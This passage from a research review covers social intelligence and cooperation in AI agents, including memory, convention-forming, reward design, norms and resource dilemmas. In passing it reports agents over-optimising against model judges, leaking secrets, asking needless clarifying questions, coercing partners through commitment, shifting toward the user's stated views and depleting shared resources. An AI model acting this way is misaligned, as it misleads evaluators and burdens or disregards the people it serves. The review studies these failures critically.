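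3. It counts how often each pair of actions came up in the opening. It then picks one of the partner's actions at random, in proportion to how often the partner took it, and looks up what it did itself at those stages.
4. It repeats that mix of its own actions for the rest of the game, whatever the partner does.

Suppose the agent and its partner open with ten stages of the simple matching game. Both choose A six times, both choose B three times, and once the agent chooses B while the partner chooses A, so the partner averages 0.9 points. The partner chose A in seven of the ten stages, so with probability 0.7 the agent commits to the mix it played in those stages, which is A with probability 6/7 and B with probability 1/7. The partner's best reply is then A, worth 6/7 of a point on average. With probability 0.3 the agent commits to B, and the partner's best reply is B, worth 1 point. The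 partner's expected score is therefore 0.7 × 6/7 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.9, the same as its average in the opening.

Loftin and colleagues prove that the partner's best reply is always worth at least as much, on average, as the opening was. A consistent partner will find a good reply by itself, because sticking to a bad one would build up regret. The agent therefore never needs to work out the partner's type explicitly. It only needs an opening that goes as well as it would between two people. With K recorded games, the guarantee is:

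average altruistic regret ≤ 2δ + D + (2(T − t)/T + 1) × ε

D = N^(2(t+1)) × |Θ| × t² × log(K) / K

|Θ| is the number of possible types. The terms with δ and ε allow for partners who are only approximately consistent and compatible. D, the data term, allows for imperfect imitation, and the formula caps it at t.

### What a million recordings buy

With two actions, two types, an opening of three stages and a million recorded games, the data term is:

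2⁸ × 2 × 3² × 13.8 / 1,000,000 = 0.064

If the game lasts 1,000 stages and we take δ as 0.01 and ε as 0.05, the whole bound is 0.02 + 0.064 + 0.150, or about 0.23 points per stage. This is a real guarantee, since the regret could otherwise be as high as 1. But the data term grows very quickly with the length of the opening:

| Stages in the opening | Data term with a million games |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 |
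| 4 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 2.8 |
| 6 | 16 |

A value above 1 guarantees nothing, because no stage is worth more than 1 point. The cap is 6 for an opening of six stages, so it doesn't help. The agent would need about 365 million games to bring the data term for six stages back down to 0.06.

The formula is loose because it allows for 16,384 different histories, while the agent can face only 1,365 before the last move of a six-stage opening. Even with the exact number, the data term is about 1.4. Some of the difficulty is also unavoidable. Loftin and colleagues prove that in some socially intelligent populations, an agent that hasn't seen the right handshake may fail completely, and the number of possible handshakes grows exponentially with their length.

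The opening can't be very short either, because the proof assumes that people reach nearly their equilibrium payoff within it. Suppose two players spend one stage revealing their types and earn nothing. Over a three-stage opening, that lowers their average payoff by a third of a point. To reduce the loss to the 0.05 used above, the opening has to last 20 stages, and the formula requires about two billion billion recorded games for that length.

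### From matrix games to Alice's team

The bound requires even more data for conversation, because there are so many possible histories. With only 1,000 possible remarks per turn, two speakers who talk at the same time could have a million different first exchanges, and the first two exchanges could go in a trillion ways. The theory treats each history as unrelated to the rest, so "thanks, that helps" and "thanks, that's helpful" would need separate examples. Language models generalise from one to the other, so they might need far less data than the bound suggests. But the proof doesn't cover that kind of generalisation, so it can't guarantee anything about a language model.

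The recordings must also include each player's type. A company has logs of its employees' messages, but hardly any record of their private preferences. A player's type is also fixed for the whole game, whereas someone on Alice's team may have a baby halfway through the project and face new constraints.

The mathematics has two smaller problems. One is that both papers define altruistic regret as a total over all stages, but the bound applies to the average per stage, because the last step of the 2024 proof divides by T. In the example above, an average of 0.23 per stage is a total of about 230 points over 1,000 stages.

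The proof also seems to omit a small loss. Suppose that in the simple matching game, the two sides switch together between A and B for ten stages, and the agent then commits to A for the other 90. The partner earns 10 points in the opening, but would have earned only 5 by always choosing A. It can then earn nothing in five of the later stages and still have no regret, because its total of 95 is what always choosing A would have earned, although the equilibrium was worth 100. The loss is at most t/T per stage, so it hardly matters if the opening is a small part of the relationship.

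A more serious problem is that consistency rules out some of what we ordinarily call cooperation. Regret is calculated with the partner's moves held fixed, without considering how the partner would have reacted to different play. A player who cooperates throughout a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with another cooperator therefore has regret in every round, because defecting would have earned more. Loftin and colleagues point out that the only outcome without regret is mutual defection. This counts as success under the theory because it is also the game's only equilibrium.

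People don't behave this way. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, people who chatted with GPT-5.2 before each game cooperated in 84% of rounds. With the experiment's payoffs, steady mutual cooperation means a regret of 7 points out of a possible 37 per round, or 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. The most reliable cooperators in the experiment therefore don't meet the paper's definition of social intelligence unless ε is large.

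Çelikok and colleagues write that the committed agent tries to "coerce" its partner (the quotation marks are theirs). The agent becomes predictable, and the partner adapts out of self-interest, without being threatened. Still, the partner hasn't agreed to this, and the result is good for the partner only by the standard of its worst acceptable equilibrium. Alice's complaint also applies to this method. A consistent partner gets used to such an agent, but Alice wanted one that listened, and nothing she says or does after the opening affects this agent's behaviour.

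### Forty episodes with the same partner

*LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) tested how existing models behave over a long acquaintance, which the theory doesn't show. It linked SOTOPIA's role-plays into chains of 40 episodes between the same two characters. Some episodes build on earlier ones. For instance, a character who has already given to one charity may be harder to persuade the next time. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 played the characters, and GPT-4 was the judge. People also played the same chains with a model as their partner.

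When the agents had full transcripts of every earlier episode, all three models scored lower on reaching their goals and on believable behaviour as the chain of episodes went on, and GPT-4o's scores fell the most. Agents confused themselves with their partner, or pursued a goal from an earlier episode. People's scores stayed high. The size of the fall in believability depends partly on the marking. Unlike goal scores, believability scores lose five of their ten points for each of eight possible faults, so two faults are enough for a zero.

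Goel and Zhu then replaced each transcript with a 200- to 300-word summary of what happened, which negotiating tactics worked and what the agent had learned about its partner. GPT-4o and Gemini now scored close to the maximum throughout, and Llama's scores declined much less. The models' main problem had apparently been the amount of text. However, most episodes were independent, so an agent could also do well by treating each one as new.

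To test whether the agents could use what they remembered, Goel and Zhu wrote five harder scenarios that depend on earlier ones. The table gives average scores out of 10.

| | Goal | Believability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no memory | 5.9 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 1.5, summaries | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1, summaries | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.2, summaries | 6.7 | 8.2 |

The summaries raised GPT-4o's score by only about one point, while people did as well as before. In one scenario, a character needs a trivia answer from a friend on the opposing team. The human player reminded the friend of helping them in an earlier quiz, when their roles were reversed, and the friend gave in. Another player learned in episode 2 that pizza could win the friend over, and used this in episode 32.

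Poor use of memory does not explain all of the agents' drop in the harder scenarios. In the trivia scenario, the friend is trying not to reveal the answer, so the two goals conflict directly, and any agent would find that harder than the average episode. The comparison also covers only five scenarios, with models from 2024.

### Saying it again

Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) come closer to Alice's situation in *MultiSessionCollab*. They gave each of 100 simulated users three preferences, such as wanting the key points at the end of a reply. Each user worked with an agent on 20 problems in each of five subjects, one problem per session. Whenever the agent went against a preference, the user objected and made no progress until the agent complied.

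When Llama 3.3 had no memory of earlier sessions, users had to object 2.98 times per session on average. When the agent wrote notes on the user's preferences after each session and read them before the next, the average fell to 1.96, and the share of problems solved rose from 41.8% to 46.4%. Most of the improvement came in the first five sessions. Even with the notes, a user with three preferences still had to object about twice per session.

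In a smaller study, 19 people worked with agents for three sessions. By the third session, coding conversations took a median of 6 turns when the agent had memory and 10 when it didn't. But participants found that the agent followed a preference better if they restated it than if it relied on what it had learned earlier.

These results address only the first half of Alice's problem, which is having to repeat herself. They don't show what happens when people give up, because the simulated users object every time. An agent whose users had given up correcting it would score very well on user effort.

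### What a shared past does to agents

People who work together for a long time also develop a private shorthand, like the pair who came to call a picture card "the monk". Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, looked for this in pairs of GPT-5 agents that described abstract shapes to each other. Partners used nearly the same words, but their descriptions of a shape overlapped just as much with those of agents from other pairs, so the agreement came from their common training rather than their history together. Human partners overlapped more with each other than with strangers, and this difference grew as the game went on.

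The agents wrote about 129 words per round and the people about 21, but the agents had much less opportunity to develop a shorthand. Their games ended as soon as one of them gave away a label, after 20 rounds on average, compared with 78 for people. With 20 pieces on the board, the average piece came up about once in an agents' game and about four times in a human one. The comparison with strangers is better evidence than the word counts, but longer games would make it more convincing too.

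Seeing more history can also make agents less cooperative. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of the same model playing social dilemmas with each other for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds the agents could see. Showing them more rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two rounds and 21% when it saw 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more however many rounds the agents saw.

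When the researchers kept the amount of history the same but replaced it with invented records of cooperation, cooperation largely recovered. So the problem was the content of the history, not just its length. A defection and the retaliation for it stay in view for 80 rounds, and the agents keep responding to them. An assistant that kept a full record of every quarrel with Alice's team might have similar trouble, though the agents in these games couldn't talk to each other to make up.

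### Learning to lead as well as follow

Later work has dropped some of the theory's demands, mostly in games without language. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need visible types. A program sorts recorded play into clusters of similar strategies, and the agent learns a good response to each cluster. With a new partner, the agent keeps revising its choice of cluster as it sees how the partner plays. In *CooT* (2025), an agent adapted to unfamiliar partners in the cooking game Overcooked within about 15 episodes. It generalised from a few examples, which the theory's exact matching of histories can't do.

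*Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence* (Luo, 2026) has similar aims to Lifelong-SOTOPIA, but trains a small model on its own social interactions and tests it on a separate set of tasks. The model went from passing 17 of 45 test episodes to passing 29, without getting worse at the easier ones. The test is small and measures whether the model keeps its skills as tasks get harder, not whether it gets to know a particular partner.

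The work closest to imitate-then-commit is *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026), which shares an author with it. *ConventionPlay* starts from the observation that an agent trained only with partners of fixed habits learns to follow them, however poor those habits are. The paper compares the agent's situation to that of a new chef, who could either fit in with how a kitchen runs or suggest a better division of labour. Its agent trains with some partners who know a single convention and others who can adapt to several, though not all. The agent learns to try a better convention for a few moves and to give way if the partner doesn't follow.

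In the most demanding version of a simulated manufacturing task, this agent scored 53.7 out of 100 with adaptable partners, while the next best method scored 14.5. Probing hurts performance when the partner can't change. In a matching game, the agent took three to six moves to adapt to a partner with a fixed habit, while most other methods adapted within three. Sriraman and colleagues put the loss at no more than 5%, though in another version of the manufacturing task the agent scored 74.3 with such partners and the best method scored 81.3.

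Unlike the agent that commits, this one keeps watching its partner and can change what it does. But both players in these tasks receive the same reward, so any convention that is better for the agent is also better for its partner. The agent never has to find out what its partner wants, which Alice's assistant failed to do.

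## What training makes agents cooperate better?

ConventionPlay's agent trained on simulated tasks that supply a score automatically. Conversations have no automatic score, so researchers usually have a model judge rate the whole exchange at the end. Training then has to turn that one rating into feedback on each message, even though some messages may have helped while others did harm or made no difference. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

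In an invented example, Maya wants to borrow Leo's van on Saturday. She asks whether it is free, and he says he needs it that afternoon. She replies that he hardly ever uses it, which annoys him. Then she offers to fill the tank and return the van by noon. Leo agrees, and she thanks him. The judge gives Maya 9 out of 10 for reaching her goal. It also rates the importance of each of her messages from 0 to 3, giving the question 1, the offer 3 and the other two 0. The table shows four ways to turn these ratings into rewards.

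| Maya's message | Same for all | Key message only | Shared out | Rated separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the van | 9 | 0 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Says Leo hardly uses it | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offers fuel and an early return | 9 | 9 | 6.75 | 9 |
| Thanks Leo | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Shared out" splits the 9 points in proportion to the ratings, so the question gets a quarter of them. "Rated separately" multiplies 9 by each rating divided by the maximum rating, so the question gets 9 × 1/3 = 3.

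If every message gets the conversation's score, Maya's jibe receives the same score as her offer. Over enough conversations, jibes should appear more often in failed ones and the error should average out, but that takes a lot of data.

### Copying good conversations

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained a model on whole conversations that scored well, treating every message in them as a good example. GPT-4 wrote new social tasks, played both characters and judged how well each reached its goal. The researchers first trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to imitate the conversations with the best scores. Imitation can teach only what those conversations contain, so the model then played both characters itself, and the researchers trained it again on the top fifth of its own conversations for each task.

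People and GPT-4 then rated goal completion in 28 hard conversations per model, with GPT-3.5 as the partner.

| | GPT-4's rating | People's rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Trained on its own best conversations | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Trained to imitate GPT-4 | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Trained on both, imitation first | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

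GPT-4 rated the fully trained model nearly as high as GPT-4 itself, an improvement of 2.46 points. People saw an improvement of 1.40 points and still rated the model about a point below GPT-4. This is over-optimisation against a model judge, in which training raises the judge's score more than the quality it is meant to measure. GPT-4 both selected the training conversations and scored the test, so any quirk in its ratings could help the model twice. But most of the gap between GPT-4's ratings and people's appeared at the imitation stage. The small model may have picked up GPT-4's manner more easily than its ability to get results.

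With so few conversations, even the improvement in people's goal ratings is uncertain (p = 0.06). But people rated the model clearly higher on two qualities that the researchers had not selected for. Its average relationship score rose from −0.64 to 1.27, and its average score for social rules rose from −1.57 to −0.46. The evidence that the model became easier to get along with is therefore stronger than the evidence that it became better at reaching its goals.

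### Crediting single messages

*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi et al., 2025) rewarded individual messages instead. GPT-4o read finished conversations between two GPT-4o agents and rated the importance of every message, as in the last column of the van table. A reward model then learned to predict these ratings from only the conversation so far, so it could score new messages during training. Qwen2.5-7B, which had already learned to imitate GPT-4o, wrote 16 alternative replies at each point in a conversation, and training made the higher-scoring replies more likely.

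On SOTOPIA's hard tasks, with the imitation-trained model as its partner, Qwen's average goal score was 6.76 before the final training step, which rewards its messages. Giving every message the same reward lowered the average to 5.61. Rewarding only the key message gave 6.64, and dividing the score among the messages gave 6.74. Only rating each message separately raised the average, to 7.21.

Training also worked better when GPT-4o could see what came after a message before rating it. When it couldn't, the trained model scored 6.69, no better than before. Whether Maya's offer was a good move depends partly on how Leo answers it.

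The best version averaged separate ratings for reaching the goal, improving the relationship and gaining knowledge, and scored 7.81. Training on the relationship ratings alone raised the goal score to 7.24, about as much as training on the goal itself. Getting along with a partner may help an agent reach its goal, or the judge may rate friendly agents higher on everything.

The score of 7.81 may be partly due to luck. Doubling the weight of any one of the three ratings lowered it to between 7.05 and 7.41, and adding a rating for believability lowered it to 6.30. Yu and colleagues suggest that believability shifted the reward model away from the goal. But when small changes have such large effects, results may also vary considerably between training runs.

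Training also had side effects. The agent's messages grew from an average of 37 words to 77, and its conversations from 14 turns to nearly the maximum of 20. Yu and colleagues see this as a sign of richer conversation, but people in the original SOTOPIA study used about 17 words per turn. The agent also gave away more secrets, and its secrecy score on the full set of tasks fell from −0.09 to −0.61. The reward didn't cover secrecy, and confiding in someone can help build a relationship.

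### Thinking before replying

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, trained small models to choose how much to think before each reply. From the shallowest level to the deepest, the agent can answer at once, consider what its partner intends, review the conversation and its goal before choosing a strategy, or imagine how several strategies would play out. The models first imitated examples from a stronger model. Reinforcement learning then favoured whichever level earned the highest reward, or the one with the shortest output if all earned the same.

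The reward measures progress. A judge estimates how close the agent is to its goal, from 0 to 10, before and after the reply. If the estimate starts at s and changes by g:

scaled progress = g / (10 − s) if g is zero or more, and g / s if g is negative

reward = (scaled progress + 1) / 2

Suppose Maya drops from 4 to 2 when she tells Leo that he hardly uses the van. Her scaled progress is −2/4 = −0.5, and the reward is 0.25. If her offer then takes her from 2 to 8, her scaled progress is 6/8 = 0.75, and the reward is 0.875. Thanking Leo changes nothing, so the reward is 0.5.

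The judge doesn't have Leo's answer here, so it has to predict how Leo will react to the message. Scoring the change in position still seems to work better than scoring the position reached. When the researchers scored the position instead, Qwen2.5-7B's goal score on the hard tasks, with a copy of itself as the partner, fell from 7.85 to 7.21.

They also reduced the reward for long messages, because early versions wrote more without doing better. Without this penalty, the agent produced about 1,600 tokens (words or parts of words) per turn instead of about 650, and its score fell to 7.56. The choice of level also reduced the amount of text. Models trained with a standard reinforcement method used the deepest level almost every time, while those trained with the new method used it mostly in the first few turns and often answered immediately towards the end.

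Wang, Chong and colleagues, whose model had the best SOTOPIA scores reported earlier, split each reply into two steps. The model first thinks and writes down a strategy, including an aim for the next message. It then writes the message from the strategy without seeing its earlier thinking.

The two steps, choosing a strategy and writing a message, have separate rewards. A strategy gets a higher reward if it is complete, if the judge predicts a good outcome, and if a message based on it makes progress. For the second step, the model writes eight versions of the message. If the judge's goal scores for them differ enough, the reward depends on progress. If the scores are nearly equal, the differences may only be noise in the judge, so the reward depends on how well the message follows the strategy. Training both steps gave a goal score of 7.65 on the hard tasks. Training only the strategy step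 gave 7.45 and training only the message step gave 7.20, so choosing the strategy seems to matter more than wording the message.

The next table compares the three methods on the hard tasks, with GPT-4o as partner and judge. All three start from Qwen2.5-7B, which scores 5.90 untrained. GPT-4o scores 6.97.

| | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings for each message | 5.91 | 7.17 |
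| Four levels of thinking | 7.15 | 7.50 |
| Strategy, then message | 7.11 | 7.65 |

Imitating GPT-4o's messages alone apparently did not improve the model's score. Imitating messages together with written reasoning raised it by about 1.2 points, more than reinforcement learning then added. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different papers, and another table in *Sotopia-RL* gives 7.39 instead of 7.17. Still, much of the apparent progress in reward design may come from teaching a small model to plan before it speaks.

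Wang, Li and colleagues claim a 15.6% improvement over GPT-4o, measured with their trained Llama-3.1-8B talking to a copy of itself, when it scored 8.06 to GPT-4o's 6.97. With GPT-4o as its partner, the same model scored 7.68, an improvement of 10%.

### Better conversations or better marks?

Yu and colleagues conclude that their agent didn't learn to exploit flaws in the judge, because its scores also rose with other model judges and with human raters. The human ratings support this only in part. The judge's average score was 6.84 for an agent trained by the SOTOPIA-π method and 7.81 for the new agent. The human raters' average rose about half as much, from 5.41 to 5.89. Adding the relationship and knowledge ratings to the goal rating accounted for 0.60 points of the judge's increase but only 0.09 points of the human raters' increase.

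People rated only 28 conversations per method, and the judge's averages seem to come from the full set of hard tasks, so the exact sizes of the gaps between the judge's scores and people's are uncertain. The correlation between the two sets of scores rose from 0.67 to 0.87 even as the gap widened. Both can happen if the judge gets better at telling which conversations went well but scores all of them too high.

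Agreement among several model judges is weaker evidence than it looks, since the judges may share biases. As a precaution, Wang, Chong and colleagues trained with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge and tested with GPT-4o, but these two models may share biases too. The researchers also had three linguistics students choose the best strategies and replies for 50 situations, and the students most often chose those of the fully trained model. The alternatives came from versions of the same model with the two steps trained one after the other, so this doesn't show that people would prefer the fully trained model to agents trained by other methods.

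### Does the partner lose?

Training may also help an agent more with some partners than with others. In a test with five partners, *Sotopia-RL* raised the goal score by 1.48 points with GPT-4o, but by 0.38 with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.17 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A version trained on the goal rating alone did slightly worse than the imitation-trained model when paired with Qwen2.5-72B, and clearly worse when paired with DeepSeek-V3.

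A higher goal score could also come at the partner's expense, because the score counts only the agent's own goal. The best evidence against this comes from two bargaining games that Wang, Li and colleagues used to test their models but not to train them. In one, a buyer and a seller negotiate a price. In the other, the ultimatum game, the players divide a sum of money and get nothing unless they agree. GPT-4o was the partner. The partner's share is the total minus the agent's profit.

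| | Agent's profit, before and after training | Partner's profit, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, buying and selling | 11.9 → 17.9 | 2.0 → 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ultimatum | 14.2 → 35.7 | 18.5 → 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, buying and selling | 3.1 → 15.6 | 0.7 → 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ultimatum | 14.4 → 34.9 | 8.0 → 41.5 |

The partner gained in every case, presumably because more games ended in a deal. Qwen's share of the total from buying and selling fell from 86% to 75%. These results don't depend on a model judge, and they show that training on social role-play can carry over to other tasks. But lessons from one game can also do harm in another, as when Madmoun and Lahlou's agents learned to defect early. GPT-4o is also a capable bargainer, so a less capable partner might not do as well.

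Developers could use profits of this kind as the training reward. That would remove the judge's bias but not the difficulty of assigning credit. For example, when two agents' merged program fails its tests, the failure doesn't show whose message caused it.

### Training for a human partner

People who use an assistant usually want the same outcome as the assistant is meant to deliver, so the difficulty is less about bargaining than about finding out what they want. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to do this by rewarding each reply for its likely effect on the rest of the conversation. After a candidate reply, GPT-4o-mini plays the user and the conversation continues for a few turns. The reward is an average over these simulated continuations:

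reward = average of (task success − length penalty + engagement)

The length penalty grows with the amount of text, up to 1, and a model judge scores engagement from 0 to 1.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model writes code immediately and, without asking, makes everything lower case and removes common words. The trained model first asks how the user wants the text handled. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the code, and scoring immediate task success gives both replies zero, since the code is wrong and the question contains no code. Scoring how the conversation turns out favors the question. With invented numbers, the reward might be 0 − 0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1 for hasty code that never passes its tests, and 1 − 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.5 for a question that leads to correct code two turns later.

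The trained model succeeded on 13.0% of programming tasks and 16.5% of mathematics tasks, compared with 11.0% and 12.5% for the same model prompted to ask questions. The similarity of its documents to the target articles also rose, from 35.0 to 36.8 on a 100-point scale. The average improvement of 18.5% that Wu and colleagues report is relative, and the trained model still failed most of the programming and mathematics tasks.

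The results with people are more encouraging. In one study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of three assistants. Of those who worked with the trained model, 56.9% gave their document one of the top ratings, compared with 39.3% for the untrained model. They also took about 10% less time. People took longest with the model that had only been told to ask questions, and one participant complained that it kept asking the same ones.

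But the trained model also asks too often. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If one question in ten were ambiguous, the training would add about 37 useful requests for clarification and 163 needless ones per 1,000 questions. Some people who wrote documents with the model noticed something similar, and one said it asked for information they had already given.

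## Do cooperating agents follow human social norms?

Training of this kind rewards an agent for conversations that turn out well, but it doesn't show whether the agent also follows social norms. A social norm is an unwritten, shared expectation in a human group about how to behave, which people uphold through approval and disapproval. An agent can follow a norm in three senses, and following it in one sense doesn't guarantee the others.

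Suppose Priya has told her team's agent, in confidence, that she will miss Thursday's meeting because of a hospital appointment.

- **Behaving as the norm requires.** A colleague asks about Thursday, and the agent replies only that Priya is away. It may have left out the hospital just because its instructions call for short answers.
- **Treating the norm as a reason.** The colleague presses for details, and the agent declines to give any because Priya spoke in confidence. It would decline however the colleague worded the question, but it would tell a paramedic if Priya collapsed.
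- **Upholding the norm when others break it.** Another agent mentions the hospital in the team chat. Priya's agent objects and asks it to delete the message.

An agent that keeps secrets may not object when another agent leaks one, and agents that do object may still leak secrets themselves. Most tests measure only behaviour. For example, SOTOPIA's social-rules score records whether a character broke a rule, but not why it followed one. Experiments on conflicting interests show few signs that agents cite norms as reasons or enforce them. CoopEval's agents hardly mentioned norms in their stated reasons, and the weakest Concordia agents did little to discourage antisocial behaviour.

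### Grice's maxims as rules for assistants

Grice's maxims are norms that people rely on in conversation. Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models in Dialogue*, proposed them as standards for AI assistants and added two more, benevolence and transparency. Benevolence means not being rude or harmful and not going along with harmful requests. Transparency means being open about what the assistant doesn't know, can't do and won't discuss. Training can work against transparency. Programs don't have favourite islands, but human raters often marked down Google's LaMDA for answering "I don't know" when asked about its own.

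Miehling and colleagues tested whether models can recognise a breach of the maxims, rather than whether they obey them, because the right amount of detail or formality depends so much on context. Three open models labelled 1,000 conversations, and the researchers compared the labels for 50 of them with their own. The models often confused one maxim with another. In one conversation, a user asked which wires to cut to damage a car's engine, and the assistant explained. Llama 3 70B marked the answer as off topic, but it was on topic and the problem was the harm it could do.

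In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) used a model judge to check the maxims on a much larger scale. Three small open models answered 376,000 questions from Reddit forums about seven countries, and Google's Gemma 3 followed the maxims best. The judge was least reliable on relevance, where one human checker accepted only 51% of its labels and the other 73%. The checkers accepted over 90% of its labels for Quality, but Grice's Quality maxim forbids saying what one believes is false, while the judge assessed whether an answer seemed genuine and reliable, so a fluent falsehood could pass.

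A shared task gives firmer evidence, because a bad instruction leads to a bad result. In VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, three "directors" each see one side of a block structure and tell a builder how to copy it. The researchers prove that an instruction is fully usable only if it obeys all four maxims. Part of the proof rests on a ratio, which counts each fact once:

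completeness = (stated facts that match the director's view) / (all stated facts, plus any facts in that view not yet on the board)

Suppose a director's view contains four facts that the board doesn't yet show. If the director states two of them correctly and adds one that is wrong, completeness is 2/5, or 0.4. If it states just one of the four, correctly, completeness is 1/4, even though one clear fact may be all the builder needs, since it places only one block per turn. Grice asked speakers to give as much information as the exchange requires at that stage. The proof depends on a stricter idea of cooperation than his, because a director reaches full completeness only by stating all the missing facts at once.

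The theory also predicts that, however strict the ratio is, false or irrelevant instructions should lead to moves that fail outright, while incomplete or unclear ones should lead to moves that are allowed but wrong. VanderHoeven and colleagues report that breaches of different maxims predicted different failures. They also found that talking reduced performance even when nobody had private information. A single builder that could see all three views finished 92% to 93% of the structure, compared with 40% to 46% for a team whose members could all see everything. The comparison favors the single builder, though, because a program with access to the answer offered it three legal moves at each step.

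### Polite by whose standards?

Miehling and colleagues acknowledge that their maxims assume a Western view of good conversation. Persian *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness, shows how much this can matter. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may say, "Be my guest this time," but the offer is a ritual and the passenger should insist on paying. In many other countries, it would be polite to thank the driver and get out.

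In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) wrote 450 such scenarios, including some where taarof would be out of place, and gave them to five models from 2024. People with varying familiarity with Persian culture answered a sample of 30.

| Share of appropriate replies | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 82% | 91% |
| Heritage speakers | 60% | 87% |
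| Non-Iranians | 42% | 82% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models followed taarof, a Persian politeness custom, about as well as people who had not grown up with it. An automatic politeness checker would have missed the problem, since it rated 84% of Llama 3's replies as at least somewhat polite, while only 42% of the model's replies met Persian expectations where taarof was called for.

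The models apparently knew more about taarof than they used. When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 37% to 69%, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. The English versions already said that the conversation took place in Iran, and removing that statement made little difference to the larger models. An agent that treated the custom as a reason to act would respond to the setting, but these models responded mainly to the language of the prompt. Native Persian speakers, by contrast, scored 82% in English.

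Newer models may do better, but the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still concludes that models reproduce the outward signs of politeness without applying its norms reliably across cultures. Training on a single "Asian" standard of politeness would not solve this, because Chinese and Japanese judgments of suitable replies agreed in only five of ten matched cases in *PragAlign* (2026).

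### Five agents and a lake

Restraint requires an agent to give up more than politeness does. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tested restraint in GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource. In one version, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than five tons are left, the stock collapses.

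When the lake is full, the agents can take 50 tons in total, or 10 each, and the stock will recover completely. Taking slightly more depletes it quickly. If each agent takes 12 tons, they remove 60, and the remaining 40 grow to 80. If they take another 60 the next month, the remaining 20 grow to only 40, which is too little for everyone to take 12 in the third month.

Most of the 15 models, all from 2024 or earlier, did worse than that and usually used up the shared resource in the first month. GPT-4o did best, lasting all 12 months in 53% of runs across the fishery and two similar scenarios. Talking helped, as overuse rose by 22% when Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions for the four most successful models.

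The discussions contained very little enforcement. About 54% of remarks were negotiation, 45% were information, and roughly 1% were excuses or punishments. When the researchers added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare, GPT-4o groups lasted the full year in only 33% of runs. In one successful run, the original four agents talked the newcomer into smaller catches, upholding a norm through conversation.

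Piatti and colleagues then tried to encourage restraint with universalisation, the moral test of asking, "What if everybody did that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that if everyone took more than a given amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Groups survived four months longer on average and gathered 29 more units in total.

However, that sentence both prompts agents to think about everyone's behaviour and gives them the safe limit. Models that were better at calculating the limit lasted longer even without the prompt, so much of the improvement might come from being given the limit. The prompt also gives agents the answer to the moral question instead of leaving them to work it out. To separate the two effects, researchers could give one group only the limit and another only the question.

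Restraint isn't clear evidence of fairness either, because a selfish agent that plans ahead would also leave some fish in the lake to catch next year.

### The last argument wins

If an agent treats a norm as a reason, the same facts should lead it to the same verdict. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* with GPT-5.4 pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A simulated user described one of 200 moral dilemmas, gave one argument for acting and one against, and then asked what to do. The researchers varied the order of the arguments, whether they came in one message or two, and other features, which produced 48,000 conversations. A model judge scored each answer from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do), and its scores exactly matched human scores 86% of the time.

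The dilemmas had no agreed right answer, so the test measured consistency. Reversing the order of the arguments changed the verdict from "do it" to "don't", or the other way round, in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. The models tended to side with the later argument. The average effect of order was significant only when the arguments came in separate messages, so the models mainly had trouble weighing arguments across a conversation. Splitting the same arguments into two messages also changed 10% to 24% of verdicts.

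Three of the models also shifted towards the user's stated view of what was right, by an average of 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Claude showed no significant shift of this kind.

Some of the reversals may be less damaging than they look. A user who raises an objection after hearing the model's advice may be signalling that the objection is important, and the model may be responding to that signal. In a close dilemma, a small change of emphasis is also enough to reverse the verdict. Since Tennant and colleagues did not repeat identical conversations with different random seeds, some reversals could be due to chance, although chance wouldn't consistently favour the later argument.

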